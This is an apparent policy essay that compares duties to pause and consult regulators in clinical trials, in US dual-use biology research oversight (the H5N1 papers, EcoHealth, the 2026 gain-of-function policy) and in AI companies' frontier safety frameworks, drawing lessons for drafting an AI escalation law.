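A new application to run a clinical trial takes effect if FDA doesn't respond within 30 days. Once FDA has imposed a hold, however, the trial stays suspended until FDA answers, even if the sponsor has addressed all the problems and FDA has missed its 30-day deadline to respond. Article 36 of the GDPR leaves it unclear whether a controller may proceed when its regulator misses the deadline. The American arrangement seems sensible for AI too. A developer that got no response in time could proceed if nobody had raised a serious concern about the model, but would have to wait if it had raised one itself.

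European law relies more on the people running the trial. Under Article 54 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, the sponsor and the investigator must take urgent safety measures, without having to ask anyone first, when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must then notify the member states concerned without undue delay, and no later than seven days after the measures are taken. If the sponsor halts the trial because that balance has changed, Article 38 requires it to obtain authorisation before restarting. An AI law could similarly let a company withdraw a model immediately but require the authority's agreement before the company puts it back.

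### London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016

Two disasters in trials on healthy volunteers exposed the limits of these duties. One was a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The British medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. On 13 March 2006, staff at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital gave the drug to six men, about ten minutes apart, and a placebo to two others. All six men given the drug had severe inflammatory reactions within 90 minutes of their doses and went on to suffer organ failure, but they survived. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had done monkeys no apparent harm. The regulator's investigation found no error in manufacture or dosing that explained the reaction, and attributed it to an unpredicted biological effect in humans.

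Nobody had found a serious risk in advance, so a duty to stop or report would have changed nothing. Longer gaps between the men's doses might have spared some of them. In December 2006 an expert group appointed by the British government and led by Gordon Duff recommended waiting long enough after the first participant's dose to see a reaction, and choosing the first dose more cautiously when animal studies may be a poor guide. The European Medicines Agency included both recommendations in its 2007 guideline on first trials in humans. A staged release gives an AI developer the same chance to find problems while few people are exposed.

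In January 2016, the French contractor Biotrial was running a trial in Rennes for the Portuguese company Bial. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme called FAAH. On 6 January, six men began taking 50 milligrams a day and two began taking a placebo. One of the six went to hospital on the evening of 10 January. Despite this warning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose the next morning. Dosing stopped later that day, but the French medicines agency did not learn of it until 14 January. The man who fell ill first died on 17 January, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

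The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, identified three major failings in its May 2016 report. Biotrial had not found out enough about the sick man's condition before it gave the other volunteers another dose. It had not told them what had happened, so they could not reconsider their consent. Bial and Biotrial had also notified the agency too late.

The late notice broke the rules, but it didn't cause the sixth dose. The decision to give that dose was made within a single night, so even a 24-hour deadline for telling the regulator would have been too long to affect it. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline and asked sponsors to write stopping rules into the trial plan. One of its examples is a serious reaction in a single participant that is at least possibly related to the drug. Under such a rule, staff don't have to decide at eight in the morning whether a colleague's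 worry justifies stopping. The revision also asked sponsors to justify their highest dose, after a French expert committee found that volunteers had received far more than was needed to block the enzyme completely.

The three-day delay that IGAS criticised would fall within the seven-day limit in Article 54, so a regulator facing the same delay under the current regulation would have to argue that it was undue. If an AI law sets an outer limit for notification, its drafters should expect companies to treat that limit as the normal time.

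### Studies in children that a local committee cannot approve

An IRB can approve a study in children on three grounds, which FDA sets out alongside its list of past referrals. The study may involve no more than minimal risk, roughly what a child meets in daily life or at a routine examination. It may involve more risk but offer the child a prospect of direct benefit. Or it may involve a minor increase over minimal risk without direct benefit, if the study is likely to produce knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has. Suppose researchers want to sedate healthy children for a brain scan, to compare them with children who have epilepsy. Sedation involves more than minimal risk, and the healthy children would get no direct benefit and have no condition to study. On that view of the facts, the IRB cannot approve the study, however valuable it would be.

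The IRB can reject such a study or refer it. Referrals go to FDA under eCFR's *§ 50.54 Clinical investigations not otherwise approvable* if the study involves an FDA-regulated product. They go to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under eCFR's *§ 46.407 Research not otherwise approvable* if HHS conducts or funds the research. Some studies fall under both rules. Before referring a study, the IRB must find that the research offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. In guidance issued in 2005, HHS also told IRBs to settle every other objection first, so officials receive a finished plan with one question left open.

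The agencies first check whether the IRB could have approved the study itself. If not, they convene experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, and invite public comment. The FDA commissioner, the HHS secretary or a delegate then decides. The study may proceed if the official finds that it fits one of the ordinary grounds for approval. Otherwise it must address a serious problem, follow "sound ethical principles" and make proper arrangements for the children's assent and their parents' permission. HHS can approve the study, require changes or refuse.

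This is very close to what an AI developer would face under an escalation duty that gave the authority a veto. When a local body finds that a risk exceeds a fixed limit, it cannot approve the activity itself, but a higher body with more expertise and a wider view of the public interest still may. There is no deadline after which a study can start without an answer. An IRB may also reject a study instead of referring it, just as a developer could withhold its model without consulting anyone.

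The parallel with clinical trials is weaker in who makes the finding. An AI company would be assessing its own model, whereas an IRB is separate from the sponsor and has no product to sell, although it often belongs to the hospital or university that wants to do the research.

### How many referrals, and how long they took

IRBs have made very few referrals. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) counted 22 between 1991 and 2010. Officials approved six and disapproved four, and the other 12 were withdrawn. In four of the withdrawn cases, the IRB later decided that it could approve the study itself. In six, the investigator gave up, sometimes partly because the review was taking so long, and in two, the sponsor or organisers dropped the site from a larger trial. FDA lists five referrals that reached a public meeting of its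 advisers, the last in May 2017.

The median time from referral to approval with conditions was 10.2 months, and final approval took another 7.75 months. Snyder and Nelson's *Food and Drug Administration’s Federal Review of a Pediatric Muscular Dystrophy Protocol* dates the start of one of the slowest cases to 1 October 2008. HHS made its determination in May 2009, but the study did not get final approval until 7 June 2010, so more than half of the delay came after the main decision. An AI law that sets a deadline for the authority's opinion should also set one for checking whether the company has met the conditions.

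Delay affects which studies reach the officials. Participants in the conference that Levine and colleagues describe feared that investigators avoided proposing research that would need a referral. In *Committee looking at 407 review process*, Celia Fisher, who was advising HHS on these rules, warned that IRBs deterred by the procedure may reject important research, or approve it by placing it in a lower risk category than it deserves.

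Officials can move faster when they want to. The 2017 case concerned a trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Boys in the trial needed an infusion every week for 96 weeks, and a surgically implanted port would have spared them repeated attempts to find a vein. In 2015 the FDA had accepted the port for boys who received the drug, but told the sponsor that an institutional review board could not approve it for those on the placebo, who would have surgery for no benefit. The sponsor knew that a federal panel might allow it, but removed the port from the plan instead.

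In February 2017, a parent whose child was in the trial asked the IRB at the University of California, Los Angeles, why ports were not available. The IRB sent its referral on 15 March. The advisers voted 14 to 0 in favour on 18 May, and FDA cleared the change a week later, 71 days after the referral. Snyder and Nelson, who both worked at FDA, point out that the children could have had ports sooner if the agency had started the review without waiting for an IRB. An AI authority should also be able to start a review without a referral. The sponsor had avoided a referral by changing its plan, which a regulator would normally welcome, but the change left children with a burden that every adviser thought unnecessary.

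That pace is probably not typical. *Draft Guidance on Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable*, which HHS and FDA issued jointly in March 2023, allows at least 8 to 10 weeks between accepting a referral and holding the meeting. The agencies then aim to publish a decision within 90 days of the meeting. The total is about five months, compared with at most 14 weeks for a GDPR consultation if the regulator doesn't pause the deadline. The draft also proposes a shorter procedure for a study that closely resembles one the agencies have already allowed. AI developers often release several versions of a model in a year, so a similar procedure would save them and the authority a good deal of time.

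### Committees that read the same risk differently

A referral depends on the IRB judging that the risk is above its limit, and IRBs disagree about where that limit is. Levine and colleagues report a survey in which IRB chairs rated common research procedures for children.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or body scan by magnetic resonance, without sedation | 48% | 35% | 17% |
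| Blood draw of 10 ml every week for six months | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| Study of how the body processes a drug, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 63% |
| First test in children of a drug found safe in 500 adults | 5% | 23% | 72% |

The third row is the clearest sign that numbers may not settle disagreements about risk. The chairs were all given the same probability of death, yet more than a third considered it at most a minor increase over everyday risk. Even if an AI law stated that a one in a million chance of mass casualties is too high, assessors might still disagree unless the law also gave worked examples. Levine and colleagues recommend publishing examples for research on children.

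In a national trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes, the coordinating centre's institutional review board (IRB) and 13 others approved the plan. The next IRB intended to refer it upward, partly because it thought the sugar drink in a standard glucose test was dangerous. The investigator replied that a child weighing 35 kilograms would drink 61 grams of glucose, slightly less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The IRB relented and approved the study six months after the first submission.

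A referral by one committee can also stop a trial at every site. In the early 2000s, researchers proposed to test an old smallpox vaccine on 40 children aged two to five in Los Angeles and Cincinnati. *Special committee looks at subject protections* describes how the Cincinnati IRB approved the study because it saw a prospect of direct benefit to the children, while the Harbor-UCLA Medical Center IRB voted 6 to 5 against it. The study was then referred for federal review, and it never took place. The federal experts sent in separate written reviews without meeting. Prentice criticised this because they could not change their minds after hearing one another.

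These cases support a rule that lets more than one assessor decide whether the developer can reduce the risk, and lets any one of them trigger the duty to consult. Such a rule would catch more real dangers, but it would also produce false alarms like the referral over the glucose drink. Those would be less of a burden if officials could return weak cases within days, as HHS does when it thinks the IRB could approve the study.

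### The standard for the higher body, and publicity

The rules cap the risk that an IRB may approve but set no explicit cap for the officials above it. The slow referral of 2008 exposed this difference. Researchers wanted to give a drug that stimulates stem cells to healthy children who were donating bone marrow to a sick sibling. According to *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk*, the panel agreed that the risk to the donors was more than a minor increase over minimal risk. One member thought this alone made the study unethical. Others replied that the regulations did not forbid it, and the panel recommended approval because the donors might benefit psychologically from helping.

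The article found no documented case in which the lack of a cap on risk had led to harm, but it still recommends a cap, with exceptions for children who understand the research and agree to it, and for studies with important indirect benefits. An AI authority would need a similar cap, because an instruction to follow sound principles would not specify how much risk is acceptable.

Both rules make public comment a condition of approval, which is harder to apply to AI. For the muscular dystrophy trial, the first commercially sponsored study to go through the process, FDA posted redacted documents and let its advisers read the full ones under a confidentiality agreement. The 2023 draft warns that if a sponsor wants to withhold so much that the public can't comment meaningfully, the review may not proceed, and the study may not either. Drug companies mostly want to protect trade secrets, but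 a developer whose model can still help someone make a pathogen would also have to withhold the requests that got past its safeguards, because publishing them would add to the danger.

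## Dual-use biology: referring research to government review

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. A study of how bird flu might adapt to people can help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help someone make one. Even if nobody misuses the results, a virus that researchers have made more dangerous could escape from the laboratory. Since 2011 the United States has tried several ways of referring such work to government reviewers. The latest policy, from July 2026, requires researchers to stop and notify the government within 24 hours if their work may have crossed into a prohibited category. Nearly all of these rules bind only researchers and institutions that take federal money.

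### Why funders hold the power

No American agency licenses biological research in general, but federal law regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, and a few kinds of experiment on them need its approval, whoever pays for the work. For most other research, officials rely on the terms of grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, can attach conditions to its grants and withdraw funding from a university that breaks them. In a table of proposed changes to its biosafety rules, NIH (2026) describes the current rules on genetic engineering as a "term and condition of award". The proposed rules would also cover natural pathogens that cause disease in people, but would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

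Funding conditions suit a government that wants to act quickly. An agency can change them without a vote in Congress, and it sees each project before the work begins because researchers must apply for the money. Its staff also know the field, but they tend to fund research they think is valuable, which may make them slower to see it as a threat. The conditions also don't cover research the agency doesn't fund. The screening of orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, calls on Congress to extend to everyone a screening system that the executive branch designed for federally funded science.

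Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a duty enforced only through grants would have little effect on them. Government contracts would give officials some leverage, but a company could always give up the contract.

### The bird flu papers and the funding pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. No rule had required anyone to refer the projects to outside reviewers before they began. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for its opinion only after the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

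In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It could only advise, and the government could only ask the journals to comply. The board considered revised papers in March 2012 and this time supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared later that year. The Dutch government had stronger powers because export controls cover know-how about certain pathogens. It required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest.

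By then the viruses existed, and the reviewers could influence only who read about them. An AI authority would be in a similar position if developers did not have to consult it until a finished model was ready for release. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy that required funding agencies to check their own projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities part of this work.

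In October 2014, after safety lapses with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Funding agencies decided which projects the pause covered. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. There was no standing body to review the other cases and no deadline for ending the pause, which lasted three years.

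### The 2017 framework and its three reviews

The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS, NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The framework is usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably both spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded most work on disease surveillance and vaccine production.

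If NIH, the funding agency, "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a review group at HHS. The group could recommend funding, refusal, changes to the experiments or extra safeguards, and NIH then made the decision. Researchers could not submit projects to HHS themselves, so the group reviewed a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it thought it needed review.

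By January 2023 the group had reviewed three projects in five years. *Science* revealed in 2019 that HHS had quietly approved the first two, which continued the work of Fouchier and Kawaoka. The department did not publish the reviewers' names. Very little research involves pathogens of this kind, so three is not an unreasonable number, but outsiders could not tell how many other projects NIH had considered and did not refer to the group, or why.

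The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the framework in January 2023. It found that HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two officials who agreed about the science in a proposal could therefore disagree about whether to refer it. GAO recommended that HHS write such a standard and tell researchers, Congress and the public more about how the reviews worked.

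NSABB reported two months later and went further. The definition covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, which the board considered too narrow. It wanted the department to also review work that could produce moderately dangerous pathogens, and to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. It also wanted researchers and their institutions to screen projects before the funder did.

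### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

One grant that NIH never sent to the HHS reviewers came with a much-disputed duty to stop and notify. In 2014 NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, began paying EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which did part of the laboratory work.

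In May 2016 NIAID staff told EcoHealth that its experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses appeared to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth disagreed, arguing that nobody had shown that the parent virus caused disease in people. It also offered to immediately stop working with any hybrid that grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, and to send NIAID the data. NIAID accepted the argument and wrote the limit into the grant. NIH later decided that the project did not fall under P3CO either.

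The Wuhan laboratory infected mice with several hybrids. In the first days, mice infected with some of the hybrids had much more viral genetic material in their lungs than mice infected with the parent strain, and in one experiment mice infected with a hybrid also became sicker. In October 2021 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that the greater sickness was unexpected, and that EcoHealth had broken the terms of the grant by not reporting it right away. He added that the viruses in the experiment were too genetically distant from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

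EcoHealth replied that it had not crossed the limit, because the measurements counted copies of the viral genome rather than live virus, and the early difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. It also said that it had given NIH the data in its April 2018 annual progress report, and that nobody there had raised a concern.

The condition specified how much growth was too much, but not how or when to measure it. In a hypothetical example, mice infected with the parent strain have 1 million genome copies per gram of lung on day two, and mice infected with the hybrid have 30 million. By day seven, both groups have 2 million. The hybrid is far over the limit on day two and well within it on day seven. A count of live virus might give a third result. A numerical limit in an AI law would need a specified test for the same reason.

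EcoHealth's point about the progress report is less persuasive as a defence. If the limit was crossed, EcoHealth had a duty to stop immediately and send the data, and including the data in a yearly report did not meet that duty. The point is a fair criticism of NIH, though, because officials had figures that should at least have led them to ask a question.

The next annual report was due in September 2019, and EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH disputed this. The HHS Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, criticised both sides in January 2023. It found that NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on complying with the growth condition, and had not followed up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due. NIH did not conclude that the growth had met the limit until it received EcoHealth's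 report. The auditors also found that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from Wuhan, that it had charged about $89,000 in costs the grants did not allow, and that NIH had terminated the grant improperly in 2020.

HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 it debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal grants and contracts for five years. EcoHealth had contested the action and maintained that it had complied. The penalty was severe for EcoHealth, which depended largely on federal grants, but it came almost seven years after the progress report that EcoHealth said contained the data. The Wuhan institute had much less to lose because it had other sources of money.

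### Boston University and the unreported experiment

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the original Covid-19 virus and the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice, which were from a strain unusually vulnerable to the virus. The original virus killed all the mice infected with it, and Omicron killed none. Emily Erbelding, an official at NIAID, told the news site *STAT* that the university had not cleared the experiment with the institute and that its grant applications had not described this work.

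The university answered that it had no duty to tell NIAID because it had funded the experiment itself. The paper acknowledged NIAID grants, but the university said these had paid only for tools and methods that the team also used in this experiment. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The university also denied having made the virus more dangerous, since the hybrid killed fewer mice than the original. It said the team would have stopped and reported at once if it had seen evidence that the virus had become more dangerous.

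Both parts of that answer expose a weakness in the rules. The hybrid was less deadly than one of its parents and deadlier than the other, so whether the team had enhanced anything depended on which parent counted as the starting point. And if a laboratory can buy its equipment with a federal grant and then pay for one experiment from another account, the funder's right to hear about that experiment depends on how the laboratory divides its spending. The dispute was over whether the team had to inform the funder, and it arose before anyone had considered whether the work needed review. An AI law could avoid this argument by attaching the duty to the model, regardless of which subsidiary or budget paid for a particular test.

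### The 2024 policy and the order of May 2025

The White House published a new policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. Researchers would identify risky proposals first, as NSABB had advised. The institution's review committee would then check the finding, followed by the funding agency. For most dual-use research, the institution and the agency would agree on a plan to reduce the risk. Work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential would also go to reviewers at the agency's parent department. The agency would still decide whether to fund it, and on what conditions.

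On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen dangerous new properties, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) says the government introduced the 2024 policy and "then quickly rescinded" it. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and none appeared until July 2026.

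NIH had meanwhile paused projects that might meet the order's definition. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, counts 40 of them, about half related to tuberculosis. Critics found this odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. Because the trigger was broad, the pause stopped work that few people would call a pandemic risk, and it had no fixed length.

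### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or restoring an extinct one. A project that could only potentially do this may receive money after review. There is no longer a list of pathogens to check against.

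The lead researcher first determines whether the project may qualify and signs a written statement of that determination. If it may, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits before applying. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful. The funding agency then looks for risky projects that applicants missed. If it is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, it sends a single government-wide review body the full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. The agency then decides.

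| Rule | Who decides that a project needs review | Who reviews it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | The government, once the work is finished | NSABB | Advice to authors and journals |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | The funding agency, within a category set by the White House | No standing body | No new funding unless NIH grants an exemption |
| P3CO, 2017 | The funding agency | A group at HHS | A recommendation, then the agency's decision |
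| 2024 policy | The researcher, with checks by the institution and the agency | The institution and agency, plus the department for the most dangerous work | The agency funds, refuses or sets conditions |
| 2026 policy | The researcher, with checks by the institution and the agency | One body for the whole government | A funding ban for dangerous work, otherwise a recommendation and the agency's decision |

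The reviewers have a narrower task than those under P3CO. They must establish that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and unlike the officials who receive a paediatric referral, they cannot approve a project that exceeds the limit. The required plan must therefore change the experiments so that they include no prohibited work. But the policy's definitions make it unclear which work is prohibited. One footnote calls for weighing the benefits of medical countermeasures against the possible harm, without explaining whether a large enough benefit exempts a project from the ban. Another passage states that the plan cannot be used to allow "potential" dangerous research, although the policy elsewhere permits that research after review.

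The policy imposes something close to an escalation duty on work already under way. If funded research starts to look potentially dangerous, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risk with the committee and inform the agency. If it may meet the full definition, the researcher must halt immediately and notify the agency, the committee and the institution's designated official within 24 hours. Only the more serious finding carries a deadline, which gives an unsure researcher a reason to prefer the milder one. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which partly provides the standard GAO had asked for. It doesn't define where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, or set a deadline for the agency to answer a researcher who has stopped.

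The rules against failing to report risks are stronger than those in earlier policies. Agencies must pass on researchers' negative statements as well as the positive ones. Each year the review body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative statements at random, but it does not have to audit any. Researchers and their institutions can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding if the researcher fails to "recognize and report" dangerous work, even if the researcher did not notice the risk.

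Institutions must also accept that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act. Under the act, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtains money by a false statement, so a university could owe more than its grant was worth.

The new review body is supposed to be an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. It has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. P3CO had none of this openness. A member of the new body could still come from an agency that wants the research done.

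### How things stand in late 2026

The procedure was still not fully in place in November 2026. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to create the review body. The policy allows 120 days in one passage and 180 in another for guidance to institutions, so that deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice, projects that NIH has flagged stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for guidance and listed none from NIH under this policy. Some of the affected researchers had by then waited about a year and a half.

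NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit ban on research that can significantly endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

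The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. That seems the most useful criticism for anyone drafting a similar duty. Because terms like "substantial risk" are so open to interpretation, the policy's effect will depend mostly on guidance and the first few dozen decisions, and researchers have to sign their statements before seeing either.

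The policy would settle some of the earlier disputes. It prohibits federal funding for research in countries of concern, which reportedly include China, so EcoHealth could not get a grant for work in Wuhan. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must now evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report potentially dangerous projects once a year. Boston University could no longer argue that an experiment was outside the funder's oversight because the university had paid for it. But the express duty to halt covers federally funded research, so the funder might learn of a privately funded experiment up to a year after it took place.

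Laboratories with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later, but this matters little to a company that doesn't want any. The U.S. Government policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research at all American organisations would require a new statute, and leaves a working group to explore the options.

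The policy also exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Review is required when someone proposes to use federal money to make the agent in a laboratory. Under this policy, a company could therefore train and release an AI model capable of designing a dangerous virus without referring it to anyone. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

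## What AI companies say they will do when risk cannot be reduced

The American rules on dangerous biology leave AI models to the companies that train them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below them.

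Under that commitment, the imagined company with the pathogen problem would have to withhold its model. But each signatory sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether its mitigations are good enough. The companies also agreed to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, where appropriate, but they did not promise to wait for a reply or to give a government any role in deciding whether to withhold a model.

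The commitments carry no penalty, and the signatories put them into practice through their safety frameworks. The wording of these frameworks matters more now than in 2024 because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both rely on them.

### Seven frameworks compared

Three of the seven companies have frameworks dated 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. For OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table gives the 2025 editions that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, so an auditor should check for newer ones.

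| Framework | If residual risk is too high | Who decides | Who outside hears | Does the company wait? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Must explain whether benefits justify the risk; will "delay AI development and deployment" if clearly ahead of rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, through redacted reports; outside reviewers in some cases | No | The delay can end when the lead does |
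| Google, 17 April 2026 | No external release until the risk is "acceptable" | "The appropriate governance function" | Authorities, with which it will "aim to share" information | No | Weaker safeguards on rivals' models count in favour of release |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | "Will only proceed" if the risk is acceptable | Not named | Authorities, about incidents the law makes reportable | No | May limit access to trusted users, or repeat the assessment |
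| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will "halt further development" at the critical level | Leadership; a board committee can review its decisions, and the board can reverse them | Government and industry, with no detail on what they hear | None described | A clause on rivals' safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stops development if mitigations fail | A leadership team | Experts, "where relevant" | None described | Covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
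| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pauses development and deployment | Designated senior executives | The public and an industry forum | None described | None that the study reports |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Does not deploy without adequate safeguards | Senior leadership receives the results | Government agencies and other developers, about threats | None described | None that the study reports |

Most of these companies promise to stop in some circumstances, which is stricter than a duty to consult, but it is hard to know when the promise applies. xAI will proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it adds a safety margin, but it does not publish a figure that an outsider could compare with a test result. A company can release almost anything without breaking such a promise if its staff are willing to call the risk acceptable.

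Anthropic lets outsiders see more of its reasoning. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside reviewers may receive a nearly complete version. Outside review is required only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review.

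However, the reviewers have little chance to influence the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to complete the outside review before the board's, and may require this later. An escalation duty would need the outside view to come before the executives' approval.

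### Google's aim to tell the authorities

Google's framework addresses the situation that an escalation duty is meant for. A model reaches a critical capability level when, without safeguards, it could create a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model that has reached this level poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would make frontier AI safer.

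The promise has hardly changed since Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced version 2.0 in February 2025. Version 3.0 included it that September, and so does version 3.1. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026.

| Part of the duty | What version 3.1 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical capability level, plus a risk that Google itself finds unmitigated and material | Partly present |
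| Standstill | No pause while authorities consider the information | Missing |
| Recipient | "Appropriate government authorities", with no country or agency named | Too vague to use |
| Deadline | None for Google or for the authorities | Missing |
| Power of the recipient | Authorities receive information and have no part in the decision | Missing |
| Penalty for silence | None in the framework | Missing |

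The trigger itself is flawed because it uses the word "unmitigated". If safeguards stop 80 percent of attempts to misuse a model, the risk is not unmitigated in the ordinary sense, even if the remaining 20 percent could kill thousands of people. Google probably means a risk that is still too high after mitigation, but a drafter should say that explicitly. The GDPR's reference to risk "in the absence of measures" has a similar problem.

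It is also unclear when Google would tell anyone. A separate rule bars external release until Google judges the residual risk acceptable, so the passage would mostly concern a model that Google had not released, or a released one whose safeguards had stopped working. For misuse risks such as help with weapons, the framework requires adequate deployment safeguards only for external deployment. Google could keep using and training the model internally, with security against theft, while it considered whether to inform a government.

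Google says it might send information about the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of its tests, and its plans for reducing the risk. An AI authority would need all of this, and a law could copy the list almost unchanged. The law would also have to require the two explanations that the Greek data protection regulator asks for: why no available measure is enough and why the activity is necessary anyway.

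Google DeepMind's internal decision process has become harder to follow since early 2025. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that could review a model, whereas versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the update, praises its stronger security standard and lower warning levels, but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

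SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own framework, but Google's promise would be hard to enforce because the company says only that it will "aim to" share the information. A regulator would have to prove that Google had not even aimed to do so. The passage would become an enforceable duty to notify if Google replaced "aim to" with "will" and named one agency and a deadline in days. It would also need a standstill to become an escalation duty.

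### Safeguards that depend on competitors

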